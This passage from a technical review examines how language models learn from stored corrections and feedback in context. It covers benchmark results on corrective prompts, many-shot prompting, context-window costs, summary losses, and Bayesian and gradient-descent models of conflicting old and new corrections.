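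*OpsMem* (2026) includes the control that the Hitachi study lacks, a version of the system that kept its initial memory. Both versions diagnosed 120 computing incidents in order, but the other version stored validated experience after each one. Over four successive groups of 30 incidents, the version that stored experience got 0, 3, 1 and 5 more exactly right than the control, or nine more in total. The counts are small and the trend is uneven, but the largest gain came in the last group, as it should if the system was learning from feedback.

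In *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among six tools for making numerical forecasts. The model reads 18 summary features of the series rather than the raw numbers, along with ten similar past cases and how each tool did on them. Across 29 test configurations, the average error was 9.1% lower than that of the best single tool, and the advantage grew as feedback accumulated. There was no such gain in the accuracy of the predicted ranges. The language model's weights stay fixed, but a small neural network that ranks the tools keeps training on the feedback, so some of the learning happens in weights.

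*S2S-FDD* (Li, 2026) is a fault diagnosis framework that turns industrial signals into written descriptions of trends, cycles and deviations, which it gives to a language model. It accepts human feedback, but its main result is for diagnosis without any examples.

### Is a text model the wrong learner?

One reply to the Hitachi result is that the feedback loop was sound but the model was wrong for the job. A language model reads a sensor table as a string of digits. A tabular foundation model, by contrast, is a transformer trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Given a set of labelled rows and a new row, it uses in-context learning to predict the new row's label in one pass, with its weights fixed.

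Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models*, propose using large tabular models for data that arrive continuously and change over time. What such a system learns depends on which rows it keeps, so they suggest two queues, one for the newest rows and one for a fixed number of older rows from every class. In the Hitachi test, the second queue would have kept examples of blocked filters available to the model throughout the fault-free stretch. They call this design naive because it preserves rare classes but not old patterns within a class.

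The proposal rests on an earlier experiment. Lourenço, Gama and Xing (2025), in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, reported that the tabular model TabPFN with a sliding memory consistently beat ensembles of decision trees that update as data arrive. A larger test, of which Lourenço is also an author, gives a more mixed picture. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, compared 16 methods on nine streams, including smart-meter readings and daily weather. Some of their averages were:

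| Method | Accuracy | Milliseconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, newest rows | 86.9% | 167 |
| TabICL v2, newest rows | 86.0% | 58 |
| TabPFN v1, newest rows | 80.5% | 103 |
| TabPFN v1, two queues | 80.4% | 127 |
| Streaming Random Patches (tree ensemble) | 80.3% | 8 |
| Leveraging Bagging (cheapest ensemble) | 75.2% | 3 |
| Repeat the last label | 41.3% | 0.2 |

On average, the original TabPFN has almost no advantage over the best tree ensemble. The newer tabular models have a clear lead but need much more computation. Keeping only the newest rows worked as well as using two queues, but the second queue may still help after a long stretch without faults, when it should be most useful. After an abrupt change in the data, the tabular models recovered faster than most of the tree-based methods.

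Frequent updates matter on some streams. When TabICL received new labelled rows only once every 1,000 predictions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on smart-meter data but by only one percentage point on weather data. The Hitachi loop also updated its prompt in batches, once per cycle.

Verma and colleagues also use a check that would have been useful at Hitachi. On some streams the label rarely changes, so repeating the last one scores well. They therefore report a measure that compares a method's accuracy $a$ with the accuracy $a_{0}$ of that trick:

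$$\kappa_t = \frac{a - a_{0}}{1 - a_{0}}.$$

A method that does no better than repeating the last label scores zero. Repeating the last label would have risen to 100% accuracy in the fault-free stretch before missing the start of the last fault. GPT-4o's apparent recovery on raw data would therefore have received little or no credit.

The nine streams do not include the Hitachi data, and Lee and colleagues leave comparisons with other kinds of machine learning to future work. A tabular model probably suits a stream of labelled sensor readings better than GPT-4o does, but it can learn only from labelled rows. If an expert writes that low airflow is harmless while the system is idle, someone would have to turn that sentence into labelled examples before a tabular model could use it.

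## Experiments on the content and number of corrections

The Hitachi prompts showed each wrong prediction next to the true label, but there was no control to show whether the wrong predictions did any harm. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested this on text classification in *Corrective In-Context Learning*. The model's scores fell when the prompt showed its own errors beside the right labels, and they fell further as the prompt contained more corrections. The researchers had expected the model to learn from the corrections.

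### Wrong guesses next to right labels

Their baseline was an ordinary prompt with eight labelled examples and no task instructions. For the corrective version, the model first labelled each of the eight examples itself, with the other seven in the prompt. Its guess then went between the text and the right label. The model also made a first guess about the new text, and the prompt included that guess too. Cut down to two examples, such a prompt for support tickets would be:

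```
Text: The app crashed at checkout and charged me twice.
Predicted label: Technical
Correct label: Billing

Text: I forgot my password.
Predicted label: Account
Correct label: Account

Text: The app froze during my upgrade, but the fee left my bank account.
Predicted label: Technical
Correct label:
```

So the model no longer labels a text from scratch but corrects a label it has already given:

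$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_{y} P\big(y \mid (x_1, \hat{y}_1, y_1), \dots, (x_8, \hat{y}_8, y_8),\; x, \hat{y}\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's guess for example $i$, $y_i$ is the right label, and $\hat{y}$ is the first guess about the new text $x$.

The experiment covered 17 datasets, including film reviews, news topics, irony and hate speech, and four models with 6 to 8 billion weights. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense varied how many of the eight examples the model had got wrong, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. The measure was macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the labels. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1, with the ordinary prompt's score before the slash and the corrective prompt's after it:

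| Share of examples that are corrections | Film reviews (2 labels) | News topics (4 labels) | Encyclopedia topics (14 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6 / 93.6 | 87.3 / 87.3 | 85.6 / 85.6 |
| 25% | 93.1 / 93.0 | 83.7 / 84.0 | 84.0 / 84.2 |
| 50% | 93.1 / 89.8 | 84.1 / 83.0 | 80.5 / 84.6 |
| 75% | 91.7 / 44.5 | 68.7 / 56.0 | 81.6 / 86.6 |
| 100% | 81.8 / 14.8 | 83.6 / 13.5 | 78.8 / 12.8 |

Across all models and datasets, the ordinary prompt was significantly better whenever at least a quarter of the examples were corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the swapped labels confuse the model and disrupt its internal representation of the task. They did not examine the models' internals, and their results suggest a simpler explanation.

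When all eight examples are corrections, the right label always differs from the predicted one. A model that continues this pattern will change its first guess every time. With two labels, this turns every right guess into a wrong one and vice versa, so if the first guesses have accuracy $a$, the final answers have accuracy $1 - a$. Three of the datasets have two balanced labels, where macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy. On customer reviews, Llama 3.1 scored 91.1 with the ordinary prompt, so always switching should give about 8.9. It scored 8.0 with the corrective prompt. Across the three datasets and four models, the prediction is within two points of the actual score in eight of the twelve cases and within eight points in the rest.

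With more than two labels, constant switching can succeed only where the first guess was wrong, so $1 - a$ is the highest possible score. For news topics this maximum is about 16, and the actual score was 13.5. The other end of the table, where none of the examples is a correction, also fits. The pattern there is to keep the first guess, and the two prompts score the same.

If this is right, the models learned a rule from the prompt that held for all eight examples but was false for most new texts. A loop that stores only mistakes will always build this kind of prompt, because the first answer was wrong in every case it stores. That should do little harm if the model answers each new case from scratch, but it is dangerous if the model has to improve a draft answer. The translation system of Yang and colleagues worked this way, and its scores mostly fell until the model could choose to keep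 its draft.

The prompt with half its examples corrected beat the ordinary prompt on encyclopedia topics for three of the four models, by 2.9 to 7.3 points. The paper's phrase for the corrective prompt, "consistently underperforms", is therefore too strong for these mixed prompts.

In the ordinary prompts at 100%, every example is one the model had got wrong, though the prompt shows only the right label. These examples did not improve the scores, and in a few cases, such as Llama 3.1 on film reviews, they lowered them. For these small models, examples drawn from their own mistakes were about as useful as any other labelled examples, or slightly less so. Preliminary runs with a 70-billion-weight Llama gave similar results, but the study did not include a model that reasons before answering.

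### The same ingredients with a better result

A year earlier, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving In-Context Learning with Prediction Feedback for Sentiment Analysis*, had also put a model's guesses next to the right labels, and scores rose. They had Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, guess the labels of 300 labelled examples per dataset, then grouped the examples by whether the guess was right. For each new text, the prompt contained two examples from each group, each with the text, the guess, the right label and a sentence telling the model whether it was right, but it gave no guess for the new text.

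Over nine sentiment datasets and five ways of choosing examples, the average F1 rose by 5.95 points. The gains were largest for emotions in tweets, where the model has to tell "joy" from "optimism", and close to zero for some product reviews. Removing or replacing one ingredient at a time shows where the gains came from:

| What each example contained | Lines of poetry | Restaurant reviews | Emotions in tweets |
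|---|---|---|---|
| Right label only (ordinary prompt) | 51.4 | 71.0 | 46.9 |
| Guess, right label and feedback | 68.7 | 71.1 | 61.9 |
| Right label and feedback, no guess | 59.5 | 69.9 | 48.5 |
| Random errors in place of real guesses | 67.0 | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Guess and right label, no feedback | 63.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 |

On tweets, almost all of the gain disappeared when the model's guesses were left out. (The poetry figures are less reliable because that test has only 104 lines.) Random errors worked nearly as well as the model's real ones, so the benefit has little to do with a model recognising its own mistakes. Showing a wrong label beside the right one may simply clarify the boundary between two similar labels.

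Three of the datasets also appear in the later study, so the choice of tasks does not explain the opposite results. The most important difference is probably the missing guess on the new text, since without it the model has no guess to switch away from. Xu and colleagues also used a mixture of half right and half wrong. When they varied it, prompts with no errors and prompts with too many errors both did worse. They also included task instructions and used a chat model. No experiment has changed only one of these things, so their separate effects are unknown.

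The gains were smaller for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. GPT-3.5 gained 4.7 points on average over two datasets, while GPT-4 gained 0.4 and 0.3. GPT-4 could already do these tasks fairly well, so it had less to learn from the corrections than it would from a company's private rules.

### Which past answers are worth keeping

Both studies assume that someone supplies the right label. Users often give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, simulated this on seven datasets of 750 to 2,147 cases each. The model answered the cases in order and learned after each one only whether its answer was right. The prompt for the next case then contained up to 16 past ones, or up to four on two of the datasets, where more might not have fitted in GPT-3.5's context window. These are averages over GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku:

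| Past answers in the prompt | Medical diagnosis | Database queries | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Latest ones, right and wrong | 55.1% | 69.9% | 33.8% |
| Most similar ones, right and wrong | 54.0% | 70.8% | 35.5% |
| Most similar ones, right only | 70.6% | 74.6% | 41.3% |

Keeping only right answers gave the best result of these four on all seven datasets. When the prompt contained only wrong answers, marked as wrong, accuracy sometimes dropped below that of a model given no past answers.

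In medical diagnosis, for example, the model chooses among 49 conditions. A thumbs up identifies the right one, but a thumbs down leaves 48 possibilities. The wrong diagnosis also stays in the prompt, where the model may copy it. An expert's correction avoids the first problem by supplying the right diagnosis.

One experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to testing corrections of that kind. Three models took turns answering and put their right answers in a shared store, so each could see right answers to cases it might have failed itself. Accuracy on diagnosis reached 83.5%, compared with 65.3% to 81.5% when the same three models took turns but the store held right answers from only one of them. GPT-4o, a newer model, also improved with a store of its own right answers, from 70.6% to 92.0% on diagnosis but only from 65.5% to 67.0% on general questions that come with documents to read.

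The designs compare as follows:

| Experiment | Kept from each past case | Added to the new case | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense | Guess and right label | The model's first guess | Collapse when every example is a correction |
| Xu and colleagues | Guess, right label, feedback | Nothing | Up 5.95 points on average |
| Wu and colleagues, all answers | Answer, marked right or wrong | Nothing | Up by at most about 4 points, down on Python |
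| Wu and colleagues, right answers only | Right answer | Nothing | Up on all seven datasets |

These results favour a loop that stores each case with its right answer and also keeps some cases that the model got right the first time. It is less clear whether to include the wrong answer. Doing so helped with fine distinctions between labels but seriously hurt performance when the new case also came with a guess. None of these experiments included an expert's reasons. The evidence comparing labels with explanations in judge models comes from deployed evaluation tools.

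### From eight examples to thousands

An expert produces more than eight examples in a day. By 2024, context windows were large enough for researchers to try hundreds or thousands of examples, a method known as many-shot prompting. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024), the standard early study, found that accuracy often rose with more examples, particularly on tasks with a structured answer. But *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that the largest number of examples was not always the best, and the 2024 study's main results came from a single model.

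More recent work with open models shows where the gains level off. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 possible labels, which is close to the ticket sorter's task. With random examples, accuracy rose until the prompt held roughly 3,850 to 5,390 of them. The larger number filled the model's 128,000-token window. Going from 3,850 to 5,390 examples raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.3%, less than the two or three points by which accuracy varied when the same examples were reordered.

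A good search worked as well with far less text. Accuracy was 83.4% with one similar example for each of the 77 labels, which is under 2,000 tokens at the examples' average length. Adding more examples by similarity lowered accuracy, which fell to 67.4% with 5,390 examples. Upasani and colleagues attribute this to the extra examples repeating what the prompt already contains. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 did better than the small model with few examples, but its accuracy dropped at the largest number.

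How much there is to gain depends on the task. Llama 3.3 had these scores with 0 to 32 examples:

| Task | None | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from regulatory documents | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| School science questions | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School maths problems | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
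| Translation, English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

In most rows, nearly all of the gain comes from the first four examples. The jump on school science almost certainly comes from the model learning the answer format, because four questions cannot teach it the science it needs for the rest. An expert who keeps correcting the format of reports can therefore expect quick results. The graduate questions need knowledge that the examples do not contain, and the small gain from four examples had mostly disappeared with 32 examples.

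Unfamiliar tasks need more examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Each model made 1.89 million test predictions. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, but de Wynter tried no more than 100, so more examples might have raised accuracy further. Simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average accuracy on half of the tasks.

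One of the findings matters for prompts that mix general rules with many corrections. As the number of examples grew, de Wynter could replace the words of the instructions with random ones at little or no cost in accuracy. A simplified version of the paper's formula explains how this can happen:

$$\Pr[Y \mid p, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_k] \;\propto\; \Pr[Y]\,\Pr[p \mid Y]\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[\pi_i \mid Y].$$

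$Y$ is the event that the model's answer is right, $p$ is the instruction and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ are the examples. The formula has one factor for the instruction and one for each example. If every factor carries similar weight, the instruction matters less as $k$ grows. The formula treats the examples as independent, but real corrections are not. Still, a rule such as "Send a ticket to Billing only if money has moved" could lose influence when it is placed below a few hundred old tickets in the prompt, especially if some of them contradict it.

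de Wynter also tested the models on data that differed from the examples. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, most of all with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or that a program had optimised. This is a bad sign for a loop that faces data drift, because its corrections always come from the past. More of them would make the model better at handling last month's cases, and perhaps no better at this month's.

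### Long explanations and models that reason

A correction with an explanation is closer to a worked solution than to a label. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 128 worked solutions, mainly to maths problems. Models without a built-in reasoning step, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, became unstable and often got worse with more solutions. Models that reason before they answer kept improving. On geometry problems, Qwen3 with 14 billion weights improved from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning text. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 solutions.

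This probably explains why, when Upasani and colleagues gave their model worked solutions to the graduate science questions, accuracy rose up to four solutions, then levelled off and fell. Their model was also Llama 3.3, which does not reason before answering. If the corrections in a loop include detailed explanations, the choice of model may therefore determine whether the hundredth correction helps or hurts accuracy.

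The usual search method picks examples similar to the new question. On the bank questions, these worked better than dissimilar ones, but on maths and detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than unselected ones. Two geometry problems can share most of their words but need different methods, so the solution to one may mislead a model on the other. A store of expert explanations has the same weakness if it is searched by the wording of the case. The order of the solutions also mattered more as their number grew, unlike in simple classification.

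Chung and colleagues read these results as evidence that the models learn a procedure from the prompt instead of looking up a similar case. The improvement with reasoning switched on supports this interpretation, but their largest models, such as DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025. The experiments also used correct solutions from datasets, which are longer and more complete than an expert's hurried note on what went wrong.

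### The arithmetic of a context window

The token limit puts a firm cap on the append-everything design. The ticket corrections needed only about 50 tokens each because the tickets were single sentences. A paragraph from a report, the model's answer, the right answer and a short explanation might take 400. If $B$ tokens are available and each correction takes $c$, the prompt holds $B/c$ corrections, before counting the instructions and the new case. For an expert who makes 12 corrections a day:

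| Tokens available for corrections | Corrections of 400 tokens | Days until full |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 4 |
| 128,000 | 320 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 208 |

Corrections fill a budget of 20,000 tokens before the end of the first week. A window of a million tokens lasts most of a working year, but the model has to read all 2,500 corrections on every call, even when none of them applies.

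The cost adds up quickly. Suppose every call leads to one new correction. By the time the large window is full, the model has read

$$400 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 2{,}499) \approx 1.25 \text{ billion}$$

tokens of old corrections. With room for only the latest 50, the same 2,500 calls take about 49 million. Retrieving ten corrections per call takes at most 10 million. Providers usually charge by the token, so these ratios carry over to the bill. Some of the work is avoidable, since a model can reuse its intermediate results for as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Deleting the oldest correction changes the beginning.

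In a smaller-scale example from StreamBench, GPT-4o read about 620 tokens per medical diagnosis case without past answers and about 4,270 with 16 of them. The input was nearly seven times as long, and accuracy rose by 21 points. That gain justifies the longer input in medicine, but it might not for sorting support tickets.

### Accuracy inside the limit

A prompt that fits in the context window may still be too long for the model to use well. How much this matters in 2026 depends on what the model has to do with the text. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) reports that leading models retrieved single facts with 100% accuracy until the text filled 97.5% of the window. A model is therefore unlikely to have trouble finding a stored correction that matches the new case exactly.

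Other questions about a long text are much harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, which had a million-token window, with a small Qwen model that could see only 8,000 tokens at a time. The small model could use one tool to read a chosen stretch of the document and another to call a fresh copy of itself with its own prompt. On OOLONG-synth, a benchmark of questions about long documents, it matched GPT-5.4 once the documents were longer than 40,000 tokens. That length is 4% of GPT-5.4's window, or 100 corrections of 400 tokens each. Sandlund had trained the small model to work this way, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy GPT-5.4 lost, but it does indicate that a large window gave GPT-5.4 no lasting advantage over reading in pieces. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

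To learn from corrections, a model may need to look up a single fact, such as "This customer's invoices go to Account", or combine text from all over the prompt, as when a rule only becomes apparent from comparing thirty borderline tickets. Good results on single facts are little evidence that a model can learn such a rule.

A correction's position in the prompt also matters. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* cites evidence that models get "lost in the middle", using the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end. The near-perfect retrieval of single facts suggests that this has become a smaller problem for simple lookups. Putting the newest or most relevant corrections close to the new case is an easy precaution, but it helps only the few corrections that fit there.

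### What eviction and summaries lose

When the prompt has no room for another correction, the simplest rule is to remove the oldest one. With room for 50 corrections and 12 new ones a day, each lasts about four days. If a mistake comes up once a month, the expert will have to correct it every month, because the previous correction will be gone. This rule keeps recent and frequent lessons, which are often the ones the expert remembers anyway.

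StreamBench allows a rough comparison between eviction and a store that keeps everything. One method used the latest 16 (or four) answers, and another searched all past answers for the same number of similar ones. The full store scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher on five of the seven datasets and about one point lower on the other two. This comparison probably understates how much eviction hurts performance, because StreamBench shuffled the cases, which made the latest answers a fair sample of the whole, and because both methods also kept wrong answers.

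When they instead grouped the database questions by database, so that the topic changed abruptly ten times, GPT-4o with a searchable store of right answers did as well as before, scoring 43.1% compared with 42.6% in the shuffled order. However, changes of topic are the easy kind of data drift, because the old answers in the store remain correct.

The other common remedy is compaction, in which a model replaces older text with a shorter summary. In principle the summary keeps a trace of everything, but Zahn and Chana found that compaction destroyed 60% of the facts in a model's context and 54% of the project constraints, averaged over five runs. The losses appeared in all four leading models they tested. The models went back to reasonable defaults without any error message.

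Experts often correct the model because its default answer, though reasonable, does not suit their company or a particular kind of case. If the summary omits the correction, the model repeats the original mistake. The mistake looks as plausible as it did the first time, so a test that only checks whether answers seem sensible will miss it.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tracked three kinds of information through three rounds of compaction, with a full new conversation added in each round. Afterwards, 62.0% of general knowledge remained, but only 36.3% of corrections about how to do something and 31.5% of facts about particular events. Assuming each round loses the same proportion, about 71% of the corrections survive each round, and only about 3% would be left after ten rounds, which an always-on assistant could go through in a short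 time. A summariser instructed to preserve corrections might do better.

Zahn and Chana propose storing facts outside the prose as "knowledge objects", which are short three-part statements such as "invoice address / belongs to / Account". Each is stored separately under a computed key. The statements don't have to be summarised, and the cost was 252 times lower in their tests. This method suits corrections that fit into one statement better than borderline judgments, where the expert's reason may depend on details that the three parts leave out. A new support ticket also arrives without a key, so the system still has to work out which stored statements apply to it.

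## Theory of interference between old and new corrections

Corrections that remain in the prompt after eviction and summarising may contradict each other. Suppose the billing team handled refunds until March and the accounts team handles them now. The prompt might then hold forty old corrections that point to Billing and ten new ones that point to Account. The model's choice depends on how it combines these examples. One theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks from training, and another treats it as something like a step of gradient descent. In their simplest forms, both theories give old and new corrections the same weight.

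### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from how a model learns to predict text. Each training document has a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. In short biographies, for example, a nationality tends to follow the name, and an occupation follows the nationality. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer which concept it is reading. A prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was", is not a natural document. The model can still infer the biography concept from it and answer "Polish". In symbols,

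$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The answer is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the $n$ examples $S_n$, and $x$ the new case. The weight of a rival concept $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ depends on

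$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n, x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n, x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n$ converges to a negative number for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions then become as accurate as possible in the limit.

The proof assumes that the model exactly reproduces the statistics of its training text, and that a simple random process called a hidden Markov model generated this text. The prompt's concept must be among those in training. Each example must also add more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. For a correction loop, the most important assumption is that all the examples share one concept, because a change of rule violates that assumption.

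Xie and colleagues also trained small models on 1,000 synthetic documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts, but it also varied by 10–40% with the order of the same four examples. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of such explanations, lists several later Bayesian accounts, including one that avoids the restrictive assumptions.

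Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea on real language models. They considered data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. A Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ results must make the same prediction for the next patient as for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n}).$$

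This is called the martingale property. It implies that if the model first invents more patients and then predicts, its average prediction should stay the same, because invented patients add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated the property in some settings. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The models are now old, and the experiments used simple synthetic data.

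Their test applies only where the order of corrections doesn't matter. It often does, and a learner that ignores order will be slow to detect a new rule.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the errors on a set of examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do the equivalent while it reads a prompt. The network's own weights stay fixed. What changes is a small temporary model, $y = Wx$, which exists only during the computation of one answer. Its error on $N$ examples, and the change that one step of size $\eta$ makes, are

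$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new case after one step is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{new}}).$$

Each example contributes its label, weighted by its similarity to the new case. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of the text, can compute this weighted sum. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make a simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. Training such a layer on regression problems produced almost the same weights. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it.

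The simplified layer leaves out the softmax, a function that turns attention scores into proportions, and the match was worse when the layer included it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the result does not carry over to real language models, which are trained on ordinary text rather than directly on in-context regression. The construction needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the matrices in LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. A gradient step over all the examples also gives the same update whatever their order, while LLaMA's answers changed with the order. Even for linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023)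 argues that transformers instead learn a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error.

Neither account closely describes a real language model, but both make it possible to calculate what happens when a learner weights every correction equally.

### Selecting a known ability or learning a new rule

Xie and colleagues argue that a prompt can only select among concepts the model learned in training. When they tested a small transformer on concepts absent from its training data, in-context learning failed. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels often did little harm, which also fits this view. If prompts only select, a correction that sends a ticket to Billing works because the model already learned the concept of billing in training, and no number of corrections could teach it an entirely new rule.

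The transformer in that test was trained on only five concepts, however, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on a large share of the internet. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle an unseen concept by combining familiar parts. Most company rules, such as "Send a ticket to Billing only if money has moved", are probably new combinations of familiar ideas.

There is also evidence that models learn new pairings of inputs and outputs from the prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on two tasks. One required learning an invented vocabulary, in which "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat", and the other required inferring which arithmetic operation the examples used. The models performed both tasks at chance level without examples and well with them. The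 invented vocabulary is better evidence of learning, because a model that already knows addition and multiplication only has to select one of them. The earlier tests with meaningless labels and with private messages also suggest that models learn new pairings.

A correction that selects a rule the model already knows may work after one example, but an arbitrary product code has to be in the prompt each time the model uses it.

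### Forty old corrections and ten new ones

The simplest learner has one number to estimate, the slope $w$ in $y = wx$. It sees 40 corrections that follow a slope of +1, then the rule reverses and it sees 10 that follow −1. If the cases are of similar size and all count equally, the estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{40\times(+1) + 10\times(-1)}{50} = +0.6.$$

The true slope is now −1, so at first even the sign of the estimate is wrong. After $k$ new corrections the estimate is $(40-k)/(40+k)$. It reaches zero at 40 new corrections, −0.5 at 120 and −0.9 at 760. An expert who makes 12 corrections a day would need about 63 days to reach −0.9.

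A Bayesian learner reacts differently. Suppose it considers only two rules, gives them equal odds at the start, and knows that each label is right 90% of the time. It makes no allowance for change. Every correction multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1 = 9$ in favour of the rule that fits it, so after $k$ new corrections

$$\frac{P(\text{new rule})}{P(\text{old rule})} = 9^{\,k-40}.$$

After ten new corrections, the learner still favours the old rule by about $4\times10^{28}$ to one. The odds are even after 40 new corrections, and the 41st makes the new rule nine times as likely as the old one.

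The learner is slow because it assumes that the rule never changes. If it instead allowed a 1% chance of a switch before each correction, the second new correction would make the two rules about equally likely, and the third would raise the probability of the new rule to 90%. However, two wrong labels in a row would then have the same effect as two new corrections, and at 90% reliability such pairs occur about once in 110 corrections.

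Another remedy is a window that holds only the latest corrections. With a window of ten, six new corrections are enough to outvote the four old ones that remain. But if a certain fault comes up once in 30 corrections on average, a window of ten contains no example of it 71% of the time. Larger windows reverse the problem:

| Corrections in the window | New ones needed to outvote the old | Chance that the window holds a 1-in-30 case |
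|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 29% |
| 30 | 16 | 64% |
| 50 | 26 | 82% |
| 100 | 51 | 97% |

A learner has to drop old corrections to follow a change quickly, but it has to keep them to handle rare cases. A correction's age alone is not enough to tell whether it is out of date or just rarely needed. Losing a rare case can have serious consequences, as when the Hitachi detector missed a blocked filter after a long period without faults.

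Discounting old examples gradually leads to the same trade-off. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied rules that drift a little with every example. They compared plain linear attention with a gated version, which shrinks its memory $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before adding each new example:

$$S_i = \lambda S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

Here $v_i$ and $k_i$ are vectors that the layer computes from example $i$. An example $j$ steps old has weight $\lambda^j$, and $\lambda = 1$ gives plain linear attention. Qin and colleagues show that the gated version has lower error when the rule drifts over time.

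In the example with slopes of +1 and −1, a weighted average with $\lambda = 0.9$ gives an estimate of −0.31, and $\lambda = 0.8$ gives −0.79. Both are much better than +0.6. But a correction from 30 cases ago keeps only 4% of the newest one's weight when $\lambda = 0.9$, and 0.1% when $\lambda = 0.8$. Qin and colleagues use one fixed $\lambda$ to keep the mathematics manageable. The original gated design computes a separate factor for each token, so it could in principle retain an important old example.

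### Several rules in one prompt

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to a prompt with $T$ tasks in sequence. Each task $t$ has its own rule, $y = \langle w_t, x\rangle$, and consists of $M$ examples followed by a question. The inputs of all tasks come from the same distribution, so an input does not indicate which task it belongs to.

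The model is a single attention layer without softmax. A mask lets each position use only the text before it. Without the mask, every prediction would draw on all the tasks, including later ones, and their order would make no difference. With it, the prediction for task $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = x^\top\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{t(M+1)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}S_s\right), \qquad S_s = \sum_{i=1}^{M}x_{s,i}\,y_{s,i}.$$

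The matrix $\Gamma$ comes from training and corrects for how the inputs vary. The sum gives every task so far, including the current one, the same weight, so this learner is a more general form of the one that estimated +0.6.

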